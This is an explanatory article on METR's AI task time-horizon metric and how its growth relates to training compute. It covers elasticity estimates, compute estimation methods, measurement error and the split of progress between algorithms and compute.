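# How AI task time horizons relate to training compute

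## What time horizons and training compute measure

The 50% time horizon measures how demanding a task an AI model can complete, based on how long the task takes a person. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025 and plots it against model release dates. Time horizons have grown exponentially since 2019, and METR's chart has become a standard reference in arguments about the pace of AI progress.

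Over the same years, developers have also greatly increased training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Forecasters want to know how much of the growth in time horizons this increase explains, because a trend that depends on compute should slow if chips, electricity or money become harder to get.

### From task attempts to a time horizon

METR first measures how long tasks take people. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks from three collections. The shortest 66 take seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. Another 97, mostly from the HCAST suite, take between one minute and 30 hours. One 56-minute task is to write a Python script that converts data from one format to another. The last seven are machine learning research problems of eight hours each.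 The team collected over 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours, mostly from professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity with about five years' experience. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. The exceptions are the research problems, which count as eight hours by design, and 21 tasks for which the researchers estimated the time.

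Then the models try. Each one works inside a scaffold, a program that lets it run commands and see the results, and makes about eight attempts at every task. METR counts each attempt as a success or a failure. (Where a task has a graded score, the pass mark is roughly what the human testers achieved.) For each model separately, the researchers then fit a logistic curve:

p(success) = σ( β · (log h − log t) )

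Here t is the task's human completion time, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The values of h and β come from the fit. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer.

OpenAI's o3, for example, has a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon for 80% success is four to six times shorter than the one for 50%. If it is five times shorter for o3, or 22 minutes, then β is about 0.86, using natural logarithms. For an eight-hour task, log(110/480) = −1.47. Multiplying this by β gives −1.27, and σ(−1.27) is about 0.22. So o3 should complete roughly one in five eight-hour tasks, even though its horizon is under two hours, and fail one in five 22-minute tasks.

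A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take humans, not how long the AI works, which is usually several times less. A model does not have an even chance of success on every task at its horizon. METR's public dashboard, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reports that GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

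Time horizons measure a task's length by how long it takes a person who is competent but new to the project. When Kwa and colleagues gave a few of METR's own software issues to outside contractors, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. Almost all the tasks come from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are scored automatically, so a two-hour horizon on them is little evidence of how well a model would do two hours of legal work.

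### The trend by release date

Kwa and colleagues estimated the trend by regressing the logarithm of the time horizon on the release date. The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. In the fitted trend, the horizon doubles every 207 days (about seven months), with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

METR (2026) revised its estimates in January 2026 under the name Time Horizon 1.1, increasing the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The time horizon doubled every 196 days over 2019–2025, but this trend relies partly on old data, because METR reused its earlier estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of retesting them. The comparison is cleaner from 2023 onward, when the time horizon doubled every 131 days on the new tasks, compared with 165 days on the old ones.

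| Estimate | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues | 2019–2025 | 207 days | 3.4 times |
| METR, Time Horizon 1.1 | 2019–2025 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| METR, Time Horizon 1.1 | since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |

Some of the gap between 165 and 131 days comes from the choice of tasks. The new suite lowered the horizons of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which makes the trend line steeper. But the old suite also showed faster growth after 2023. Analysts have offered several explanations for this, and reinforcement learning is a prominent one.

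By 2026, METR's suite had too few long tasks to measure the most capable models reliably. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, though Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour figure literally. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview then reached "at least 16 hours". Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, summarising press coverage, notes that only 5 of the 228 tasks were that long. METR's dashboard therefore labels any measurement above 16 hours on the 1.1 suite as unreliable.

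That ceiling applies to the 1.1 suite. METR published new results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds tasks with far longer estimated human times, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) repeats the headline values, which reached the press through The Information. It reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That rate is equivalent to about tenfold growth a year.

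The slope of this trend is more reliable than any single model's horizon. A task that is easy for AI raises every model's horizon, which moves the line up without changing its slope much. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, although a systematic error in those times could shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3.

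### Training compute and how analysts estimate it

Developers of the leading models seldom publish their training compute, so analysts reconstruct it in one of two ways. If they know the model's size and the amount of training data, they use a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it trains on. The factor of six is the number of operations per parameter for each token. About two of these, a multiplication and an addition, process the token, and about four work out how the parameter should change. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

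When a model's size and amount of training data are secret, analysts can sometimes estimate compute from the hardware instead. They multiply the number of chips by each chip's peak speed, the length of the training run, and the fraction of peak speed the chips achieve in practice. Ten thousand chips with a peak of 10^15 operations a second, running for 100 days at 40% of that peak, perform about 3.5 × 10^25 operations. Both methods involve guesswork for closed models, and the errors are sometimes large. The size-and-data rule is also usually applied only to the initial text-prediction stage, so heavy reinforcement learning afterwards needs a separate estimate.

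Training compute excludes the computing used for experiments before a developer settles on a design and for serving customers after the model's release, though people often include both.

Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of AI models, estimates that training compute for leading models has recently grown by a factor of about 4 to 5 a year, doubling every 5 to 6 months. Kwa and colleagues cite an older and somewhat slower range, a doubling every 6 to 10 months, or a factor of 2.3 to 4 a year.

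### What release date stands in for

Release date predicts a model's time horizon well only because several factors that affect the time horizon have risen together year after year. Developers have trained models with more compute, found algorithms that get more from each operation, and put more work into post-training, the stage after text prediction in which a model learns, among other things, to carry out long tasks. Since OpenAI's o1, they have also let models use more compute while answering.

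Each of these has grown roughly exponentially, or at least steadily, so a straight line fits the log of time horizon against date very well. Kwa and colleagues report that the fit explains at least 96% of the variance. The fit would be just as good whether compute caused nearly all of the growth in time horizons or rather little of it. The difference matters a great deal for extrapolation, because a line fitted against dates assumes that all of these factors keep growing as before.

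METR's paper discusses compute briefly in an appendix. Kwa and colleagues note that the training compute of the most impressive language models has risen at least 10,000-fold since GPT-2, and they doubt there is capacity for many more orders of magnitude within five years. They guess that limits on compute will slow the growth of time horizons "somewhat", and that extra investment in algorithms will partly offset the slowdown. They don't quantify either effect.

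All the trend lines in METR's 2025 paper, Time Horizon 1.1 release and dashboard use dates, and none of the three contains a regression of time horizon on FLOP. Other analysts, including one of the paper's co-authors writing separately, have run such regressions by matching METR's horizons with outside estimates of compute.

### Reading a slope, and the growth identity

Those regressions plot the logarithm of the time horizon against the logarithm of training compute. A straight line on this plot is a power law, and its slope is the exponent. If compute is multiplied by k, the horizon is multiplied by k raised to the power of the slope. At a slope of 0.5, ten times the compute gives a horizon about 3.2 times as long (10^0.5), and doubling the horizon takes four times the compute. At a slope of 1, the horizon grows in proportion to compute.

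METR's figures allow a crude estimate of how time horizon rises with training compute. The horizon grew about 3,300-fold, or 3.5 orders of magnitude, from GPT-2's two seconds to o3's 110 minutes, while compute grew by at least four orders of magnitude. Dividing 3.5 by four gives a slope of at most about 0.9. This raw slope also reflects the many other differences between GPT-2 and o3. A forecaster needs the compute elasticity, which is the percentage rise in time horizon from 1% more training compute when the algorithms stay the same.

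The two are linked by simple algebra. Let C be training compute and A an index of how efficient the algorithms are, so that doubling A is worth as much as doubling C. Their product is effective compute. If the time horizon h follows a power law in effective compute with elasticity ε, then

h = constant × (A × C)^ε

and taking logarithms gives

log h = constant + ε · (log C + log A)

Every term except the constant changes over time. Writing g for the yearly change in the logarithm of each quantity,

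g(h) = ε · ( g(C) + g(A) )

In words, horizon growth equals the compute elasticity times the sum of compute growth and algorithmic progress. (The sum is a sum of logarithms, so in ordinary terms the yearly factors multiply.)

If training compute grows 4.5 times a year and algorithms improve threefold, effective compute grows 13.5 times a year. With an elasticity of 0.5, the time horizon grows by the square root of that, about 3.7 times a year, which is a doubling every 194 days. That almost exactly matches METR's long-run trend, but the match isn't evidence for these inputs, because a tenfold yearly improvement in algorithms and an elasticity of 0.34 would give the same doubling time.

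Once compute stops growing, the horizon would double about every 15 months in the first version and about every 11 months in the second. The trend by date isn't enough to determine which version is right, because it gives one equation with two unknowns, the elasticity and the rate of algorithmic progress.

The identity also rests on two assumptions that may fail. It treats every improvement in method as extra compute, which fits poorly with post-training aimed specifically at long tasks. It also takes the elasticity to be constant, so that each tenfold increase in horizon requires the same multiple of effective compute. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, gives a reason to doubt the second assumption. Fithian refitted METR's data without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, and found the relation nearly flat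 between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. A slope fitted mostly to models in that flat range could overstate the gain from the same increase in compute at longer horizons.

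## Fitting time horizon directly to training compute

The simplest way to relate time horizons to compute is to plot METR's time horizons against training FLOP instead of release date. The July 2025 LessWrong forum post *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* did this using 50% time horizons read off METR's interactive graph and training compute from Epoch AI's database. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of both had a slope of 0.694. Ten times the compute therefore went with a horizon about five times as long (10^0.694 ≈ 4.9), and a doubling of the horizon went with about 2.7 times the compute.

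The fit is mediocre, explaining 73% of the variance in log horizon (R² = 0.73). The analyst was surprised that release date did better. METR's fit by date explains at least 96% of the variance, though on a somewhat different set of models.

The analyst later added a version with only OpenAI's GPT models, which were GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Those points lie much closer to a line, and the slope is 0.509, so ten times the compute goes with about 3.2 times the horizon. But four points leave the slope uncertain. Even if the line explained 97% of the variance, the usual 95% interval for its slope would run from about 0.24 to 0.78, so it is compatible with the full sample's slope of 0.694. One commenter pointed out that DeepSeek's R1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which both had substantial reinforcement learning, sit above the GPT line. Newer training methods may explain some of the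 extra steepness in the full sample.

### Why the raw slope is not the effect of compute

Both figures are raw slopes, so they mix the effect of compute with that of the better algorithms in later models. The "kind of" in the post's title refers to this problem. The analyst's example is Qwen2 72B, an open model from Alibaba, which used roughly as much training compute as GPT-3.5 but has a much longer time horizon, a gap that a difference in compute can't explain.

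The growth identity gives the approximate size of the bias. Dividing both sides by compute growth gives

raw slope ≈ ε · ( 1 + g(A) / g(C) )

where g(A) is algorithmic progress and g(C) is compute growth, both in logarithms. The table applies this to both of the analyst's slopes, assuming that compute grows 4.5 times a year.

| Algorithmic progress | Elasticity if the raw slope is 0.694 | Elasticity if the raw slope is 0.509 |
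|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| 2 times a year | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| 3 times a year | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| 10 times a year | 0.27 | 0.20 |

With threefold algorithmic progress, a tenfold increase in compute alone would lengthen the horizon about 2.5 times, half the factor the post's title suggests. With tenfold algorithmic progress, the same increase in compute would nearly double the horizon.

The formula assumes that compute and algorithms rise in step. In general, the ratio in the brackets is the slope of log algorithmic efficiency on log compute across the models in the sample. If the sample included both large and small models from the same year, compute and algorithmic efficiency would be less closely linked, and the raw slope would be closer to the elasticity. METR's sample isn't like that. A commenter who apparently worked on METR's paper wrote that the correlation with compute is weak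 partly "because we filtered for frontier models". The commenter expected a much better correlation if people trained models of all sizes, with a design suited to each size.

There are two reasons to agree. Leading models released around the same time tend to have similar amounts of compute, so compute varies little independently of release date. Filtering by capability also hides part of the relation between compute and time horizon. A model with little compute is included only if something else made it unusually good, while a large model that performs worse than expected may be left out, so the remaining models have similar horizons despite their differences in compute.

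The gap in R² is weak evidence against compute as a cause, because release date is a proxy for all the inputs and analysts know it exactly.

Algorithms are not the only thing missing from the regression. Another commenter argued that task-relevant data drives the trend, and that compute mostly makes it possible to use the data. The amount of data enters the FLOP count, but its relevance doesn't. shash42 (2025), in *How to game the METR plot*, describes how a developer could exploit this. The topics of METR's HCAST tasks are public, and many of those between about 1.5 and 3.5 hours are cybersecurity contests or machine learning exercises. A developer could train on similar tasks and lengthen its model's horizon for little extra compute. (shash42 does not accuse anyone of doing this for the sake of the chart, since developers have other reasons to want these skills.)

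One commenter on the compute post tried to get around the problem by using effective compute instead of raw FLOP, with OpenAI's o3 guessing the figure for each OpenAI model. The commenter estimated that a one-month horizon would require about 3.5 orders of magnitude more effective compute than o3. If a month means 167 working hours, that implies an elasticity of about 0.56. The commenter warned that the exercise "doesn't really make sense". That seems right, because o3's guesses probably reflect what it has read about each model's capabilities, which makes the relation partly circular.

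### Missing and uncertain compute estimates

In mid-2025 Epoch AI's dataset had no training compute for o1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, or Claude 4 Opus and Sonnet. These models fall at the capable end of the line, where each point would have a lot of influence on the slope. METR had no time horizons for the Llama and Grok models, though it added Grok-4 a week after the post appeared, according to its dashboard's update log.

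A year later, in a comment on *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, someone who appears to be its author no longer considered the data relevant. Horizons had grown faster since models began to reason in text before answering, and Epoch AI still lacked accurate compute figures for recent closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The remaining options were the four old GPT models, which predate these methods, and open models with better compute estimates. The commenter had not tried using the open models.

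The training compute estimates that do exist can be imprecise. Epoch AI grades its entries by confidence, with a 90% range of about a factor of 3 either way for "confident" entries, 10 for "likely" ones and 30 for "speculative" ones.

Random errors of this kind flatten the slope. Imagine six models, two each with a true training compute of 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, whose horizons lie exactly on a line with a slope of 0.7. Now suppose that analysts overestimate the compute of one model in each pair by a factor of 3 and underestimate the other's by the same factor. The horizons haven't changed, but the points have spread out sideways, and the best-fitting line has a slope of only 0.52. The general rule is

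fitted slope ≈ true slope × V / (V + E)

where V is the variance of true log compute across the models and E is the variance of the errors. The damage is worse when the models are close together. If the three levels of compute were 10^25, 10^25.5 and 10^26, the same errors would reduce the slope from 0.7 to 0.30. An analyst who drops the older models to get a more current slope therefore makes this problem worse.

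The R² of 0.73 roughly limits how much errors in compute could have flattened the slope. If those errors caused none of the scatter, the true raw slope would be the fitted 0.694. If they caused all of it, the true slope would be 0.694 / 0.73, or about 0.95. With threefold algorithmic progress, this range corresponds to an elasticity between 0.40 and 0.55. Measurement error lowers the estimate and algorithmic progress raises it, but there's no reason to expect the two effects to cancel.

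The limit holds only for random errors, and reinforcement learning introduces a systematic one. A chip can process many tokens at once during text prediction, but during reinforcement learning the model writes long answers one or a few tokens at a time, so the chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. A commenter on the post gave the example of a model with 2 trillion parameters, of which 250 billion are active for each token, running on 32 of Nvidia's H200 chips. Writing 200 answers in parallel at 40 tokens a second each takes about 4 × 10^15 operations a second, which is 12% of the hardware's peak of 32 × 10^15. People usually assume 40% for text prediction.

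If a developer gives equal chip time to text prediction and reinforcement learning at those rates, reinforcement learning doubles the run's chip time but adds only 30% to its FLOP. This moves the model right by about a tenth of an order of magnitude on a logarithmic compute axis. If the analyst's estimate covers only text prediction, the model doesn't move at all, and any gain in horizon from reinforcement learning appears to have required no extra compute.

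### Noise and uneven spacing in the horizons

Random errors in the horizons move points up and down, which lowers the R² but does not flatten the slope. These errors can still be very large. By shash42's count, METR's original suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range in which the leading models improved during 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on nearly 60% of tasks between one and two hours, yet METR estimated its horizon at 59 minutes because it failed all six tasks between two and four hours, which pulled the fitted curve down.

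For Claude Opus 4.5, METR estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that interval is 11 times the bottom, which corresponds to a more than 30-fold difference in compute on a line with a slope of 0.694. A single recent model therefore adds very little information about the slope. Of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), only five have measured human times.

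shash42 also suspected that METR's logistic curve produces the exponential trend almost automatically. This objection did not hold up well. A METR employee, commenting in a personal capacity, replaced the logistic curve with a deliberately crude straight line and still found exponential growth. Another commenter estimated success rates only from tasks near each length, and got wider intervals but a similar trend. The employee's explanation was that the lengths of METR's tasks are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, and models' scores on them have risen at a fairly steady rate.

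Small differences in score become large differences in horizon. One commenter gave overall scores of 75% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 70% for GPT-5, but Opus 4.5's horizon is about twice as long.

Errors that depend on a model's capability are more of a concern because they change the slope of the fitted line. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) identifies one such error, in which noise in the human times tends to inflate the 50% horizons of the most capable models. Correcting for it might lower those horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%. A 30% reduction for the most capable models would lower the slope by roughly 0.04 if the models span four orders of magnitude of compute, but by about 0.15 if they span only one.

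ErnestScribbler notes another possible bias, in the opposite direction. METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, and their times, shorter than a typical professional's, would understate the longest horizons. ErnestScribbler could not test this with the public data.

The horizon scale may also be uneven. In the October 2026 reanalysis that found little change in difficulty between 2 and 30 minutes, Drew Nguyen and Fithian used one flexible curve to convert human time into difficulty for all 26 models. The curve predicted results on held-out tasks better than a straight line did. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of those horizons moved outside METR's 95% intervals. GPT-4, with a horizon of about 4 minutes, is in that range and is one of the four points in the GPT-only regression.

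Even with the algorithms held fixed, a tenfold gain in horizon should therefore take more compute at some horizon lengths than at others. A straight-line fit averages over these differences.

Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's general ability on METR's tasks without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than the corrected horizons did. METR's straight-line assumption seems to smooth over the flat stretch. The LessWrong slope may therefore be a better measure of how ability grows with compute than of how task length grows with it.

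### Testing the post's extrapolation

The analyst extended the line to 10^31 FLOP, which they described as an optimistic upper bound on the compute anyone could use for training. That much compute would give a horizon of about 2.5 months. Tasks that take a person 100 years would need around 10^35 FLOP, so the analyst concluded that superintelligence was a very long way off without breakthroughs in software or hardware.

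The upper bound assumes far more hardware than it appears to. It is based on 500,000 "units" of Nvidia's GB300 running for a year at 90% of peak speed with 8-bit arithmetic. To reach 10^31 FLOP, each unit would need a peak speed of about 7 × 10^17 operations a second. No single chip comes close to that, but it matches the advertised speed of a rack of 72 chips, so the calculation assumes about 36 million chips. Half a million individual chips would provide about 1.4 × 10^29 FLOP, and the same line would give a horizon of roughly 90 hours.

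The 2.5 months also need converting to working time. A commenter noted that the figure appears to count hours around the clock, which would make it about 1,800 hours, or close to a year of full-time work.

By November 2026, the update by Kinniment and colleagues had reported a horizon of about 40 hours, or one working week, for GPT-6 Astra. On the fitted line, that horizon requires about 4 × 10^28 FLOP. OpenAI has not published the model's training compute, so it can only be estimated roughly. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. If training compute grew 4.5 times a year from there, a leading model in late 2026 would have used about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, a tenth of what the line requires. With that much compute, the line predicts a horizon of only 8 hours.

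A fivefold miss on one model isn't decisive. GPT-6 Astra may have used much more compute than the trend suggests, and Faisal reports that most of the human times in METR's new suite are estimates. Nguyen and Fithian also point out that there is no particular reason for difficulty to keep rising in the same way beyond about 30 hours, the length of the longest tasks in the older suite.

The change in growth rates is stronger evidence against the line. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* (2026) puts horizon growth at about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year since, which matches the rate in METR's November update. If training compute grew 4.5-fold a year throughout, the raw slope was about 0.73 before 2024, close to the analyst's 0.694, and has been about 1.5 since. Training compute would have to grow about 28-fold a year to keep the slope at 0.694 while horizons grow tenfold.

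## Holding algorithms fixed to isolate the effect of compute

Developers often release a family of models in several sizes, trained with nearly the same method and data, so differences in time horizon within a family come almost entirely from compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) makes this comparison within Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families.

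They fitted one equation to 30 data points:

log h = a constant for each combination of family and benchmark + ε · log C

The constants absorb differences in level between groups, such as those caused by one developer's better training data or an easier benchmark. All the groups share a single slope, ε, which estimates the compute elasticity at about 0.454. Multiplying compute by 10 therefore multiplies the horizon by about 2.8, and doubling the horizon takes about 4.6 times the compute.

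The shared slope explained 90.6% of the variance left over after the constants (the partial R²), although the points flattened out at the top. Whitfill and colleagues suspected that this was partly due to how Meta scaled its models. Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, about 15 trillion tokens, so the small models had far more training text per parameter than the large ones. Developers of successive leading models have probably kept that ratio steadier.

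To correct for this, the team used the Chinchilla formula, a 2022 scaling law that predicts a model's training loss (its error in predicting text) from its size and amount of data. They replaced each model's actual compute with the least compute that could have reached the same loss. With the formula's published constants, the 8-billion-parameter Llama needed about half the compute Meta used to train it, while the two larger models needed at least 88% of theirs. Lowering the smallest model's compute figure brings the points closer to a straight line, and the partial R² rose to 0.949. The elasticity of 0.454 comes from this adjusted fit. Because the adjustment also widens the range of compute, the slope on raw FLOP would have been somewhat steeper.

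### How far to trust 0.454

The evidence is weaker than the number of points, 30, suggests. Llama 3.1 comes in three main sizes, so probably only three of the points are horizons measured on METR's own tasks, and Whitfill and colleagues say they measured those less carefully than METR normally does. The other points are Qwen models, which appear once for each benchmark, with horizons imputed from scores on tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A systematic error in that conversion would bias most of the data.

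Some flattening also remained after the adjustment. When the team let the fitted line bend, the partial R² rose to 0.972 and the elasticity fell as compute grew. The leading models of 2026 use far more compute than the largest Llama 3.1, so an elasticity of 0.454 may be too high for them. Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the test decisive.

Results from other model families suggest the opposite. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025), a project of Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, combines 38 benchmarks into one capability index for 179 models and measures how the index rises with compute within several families. It also finds that a model's time horizon in minutes is roughly exp(3.69 × index − 4.58). Multiplying each family's slope by 3.69 therefore gives a rough compute elasticity for time horizon.

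| Model family | Rise in index per unit of natural log compute | Implied compute elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.66 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.44 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.15 | 0.55 |

The Llama 3.1 figure is almost the same as 0.454, but the two families that Whitfill and colleagues chose have the lowest slopes of the four. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of their own Llama 3.1 result and could not explain it. They left Qwen 2.5 out of their main analysis because they class it as distilled. Its models learned partly from a larger model's output, and the compute behind that output is not counted in their own training compute. Whitfill and colleagues judged the effect of distillation minimal. The conversion from index to horizon is too loose (R² = 0.85) for the table to give a better estimate, but the table makes an elasticity of 0.6 or 0.7 hard to rule out.

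### Why the relation might be a power law

A simple model of long tasks predicts a power law. Suppose a task has n steps, the AI must get every step right, and it gets each one wrong with probability e, independently of the others. Its chance of completing the task is

p(success) = (1 − e)^n

Setting this to one half and solving for n gives the longest chain the AI completes half the time:

n = ln(0.5) / ln(1 − e) ≈ 0.693 / e

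With an error rate of 1% per step, the AI can manage 69 steps. Halving the error rate to 0.5% doubles that to 138. If each step takes a person the same time τ, the 50% time horizon is

h ≈ 0.693 · τ / e

so the horizon varies inversely with the error per step. Now suppose that the error falls as a power of training compute, e = k · C^(−α). Substituting this gives

h ≈ (0.693 · τ / k) · C^α

which is a power law whose exponent α is the compute elasticity.

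*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown et al., 2026) builds on earlier theoretical work to relate the error per step to the part of the training loss that more compute can remove. The paper estimates that, under Chinchilla scaling, halving the error takes about 90 times as much compute. If error is proportional to compute^(−α), then 90^α = 2 and α = ln 2 / ln 90, or about 0.15.

The elasticity measured in the Llama and Qwen families is three times the derived exponent of 0.15. This comparison combines figures from two papers, neither of which makes it. At the derived exponent, ten times the compute would multiply the horizon by 1.4, compared with 2.8 at the measured elasticity, and doubling the horizon would take 90 times the compute instead of 4.6 times. The derivation explains why the relation could be a straight line on logarithmic axes, but it greatly underestimates the slope.

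The link between loss and steps is the most likely weak point. A model can produce an unexpected word without harming its work, and it can fix a real mistake. As compute grows, the rate of uncorrected mistakes in a long task could therefore fall much faster than the error in predicting text.

Another possibility is that the steps are not independent. Ududec (2025), in *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, a talk by a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, keeps the chain of necessary steps but relaxes that assumption. Leaving out noise and differences between individual tasks, the chance of success becomes

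p(success) = exp( −c · t^a )

where t is the task's length, c depends on the model, and a = 1 corresponds to independent steps. If a is below 1, each additional hour of work adds less risk than the one before. The horizon then grows as C^(α/a), so an a of about 0.34 would turn 0.15 into 0.454.

METR's data rule out a value that low. In this formula, the 50% horizon is 3.1^(1/a) times the 80% horizon, so it would be nearly 30 times as long. The measured ratio is four to six, which puts a between roughly 0.6 and 0.8 and the predicted elasticity between 0.19 and 0.24. Dependence between steps could therefore account for some of the discrepancy, but not most of it. The formula does explain why the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at the same rate, which also puzzled Ududec. Their ratio depends only on a, so it stays the same as models improve.

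### From the elasticity to algorithmic progress

A measured elasticity supplies one of the two unknowns in the growth identity, so the other follows. Solving for algorithmic progress gives

g(A) = g(h) / ε − g(C)

Whitfill and colleagues applied this to the non-Chinese models in METR's data that have compute estimates. They got 1.265 in natural-log units a year, which means that the compute needed for a given time horizon falls by a factor of about 3.5 every year. METR's original trend of 3.4 times a year is 1.22 in log units, and dividing by 0.454 gives 2.69. Subtracting 1.43 for compute growth of about 4.2 times a year leaves roughly 1.26.

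The 95% interval runs from 0.667 to 3.614 in log units, or a factor of 1.9 to 37 per year. The upper end is so high because the elasticity is in the denominator. With the same trends in horizon and compute, an elasticity of 0.35 would imply algorithmic progress of about a factor of 8 per year, while 0.62, the average for the three Llama generations in the table above, would imply only a factor of 1.7.

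Whitfill and colleagues note that 3.5 is close to the estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which found that the pretraining compute needed for a given performance fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year, halving about every 8.4 months. This agreement only weakly supports the new figure, because that figure also includes gains from post-training and its interval would contain most published estimates. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, reports that published estimates range from 3 to 60 times a year.

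The two estimates can also predict the raw slope across released models. If compute grows 4.5 times a year, or 1.50 in log units, the predicted slope is

0.454 × (1 + 1.27 / 1.50) ≈ 0.84

*10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* reports a slope of 0.694. Given the errors in the compute estimates, the true slope could be as high as about 0.95, so the two are compatible. The slope of 0.509 for the four GPT models fits less well. Taken literally, it would allow algorithmic progress of only about 1.2 times a year, but four data points are too few to establish that.

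This is a weaker test than it seems, because Whitfill and colleagues chose the rate of algorithmic progress that makes the identity hold. The predicted slope is therefore little more than METR's horizon growth divided by compute growth. The elasticity comes from different data, so the comparison could still have failed if the raw slope had been below 0.454, which would have implied that algorithms were getting worse.

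The faster growth since 2024 is harder to reconcile with the estimates. If horizons grow tenfold a year while compute growth stays at 4.5 times a year and the elasticity at 0.454, algorithmic progress has to be about 35 times a year, just inside the top of the interval. Either methods have improved extraordinarily fast, or the elasticity estimated from two families of 2024 models no longer applies.

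### The software share

The same numbers divide horizon growth between algorithms and compute. The elasticity multiplies both terms in the growth identity, so it cancels out of the fraction:

software share = g(A) / ( g(A) + g(C) )

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) estimates the share of growth in time horizons that comes from algorithms, for use in a model of whether AI research could keep accelerating with no growth in compute. Using Whitfill and colleagues' figure for algorithmic progress and compute growth of 4.5 times a year, Tadepalli calculates a share of 1.27 / (1.27 + ln 4.5) = 0.46. The ends of the confidence interval give 0.31 and 0.71.

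Tadepalli then applies the 0.46 share to METR's faster trend since 2023, which grows by 1.93 log units a year, although the share comes from the slower long-run trend. If the elasticity and compute growth have not changed, compute adds 0.454 × 1.50 = 0.68 log units a year in both periods. That is 35% of the faster growth, which raises the software share to 65%. The difference hardly affects Tadepalli's conclusions, because the share accounts for about 1% of the uncertainty in the model's main result.

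As a cross-check, Tadepalli uses the capability index from Ho and colleagues. They took the average slope of the index against log compute within the three Llama generations, 0.168, and used it to subtract compute's contribution from each model's score. Among the most capable models, the remainder rose by 0.30 index units a year, which they attribute to better algorithms. Tadepalli compares this with 0.27 units a year from compute, about what a slope of 0.168 gives if compute grows fivefold a year. Software's share of the total gain is then 0.52.

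The two shares are close but not independent, because both depend on slopes measured within Llama families. The index result is also very sensitive to the choice of family. Ho and colleagues give a range of 0.1 to 0.5 units a year for software, compared with total growth of 0.55, so software's share could be from about a fifth to nine-tenths.

This analysis decomposes a general capability index, not time horizon. The index draws on many tests of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning, and relatively few of its benchmarks resemble METR's long software tasks. Epoch AI does not appear to have published a regression of time horizon on training compute, and the horizons on its *METR Time Horizons* page come directly from METR.

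### Algorithmic gains that depend on scale

All of these shares depend on the assumption that a better algorithm is worth the same multiple of compute at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption by training small language models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. Most changes, such as new activation functions and ways of encoding word order, each cut the compute needed by less than half, and the savings did not grow with scale.

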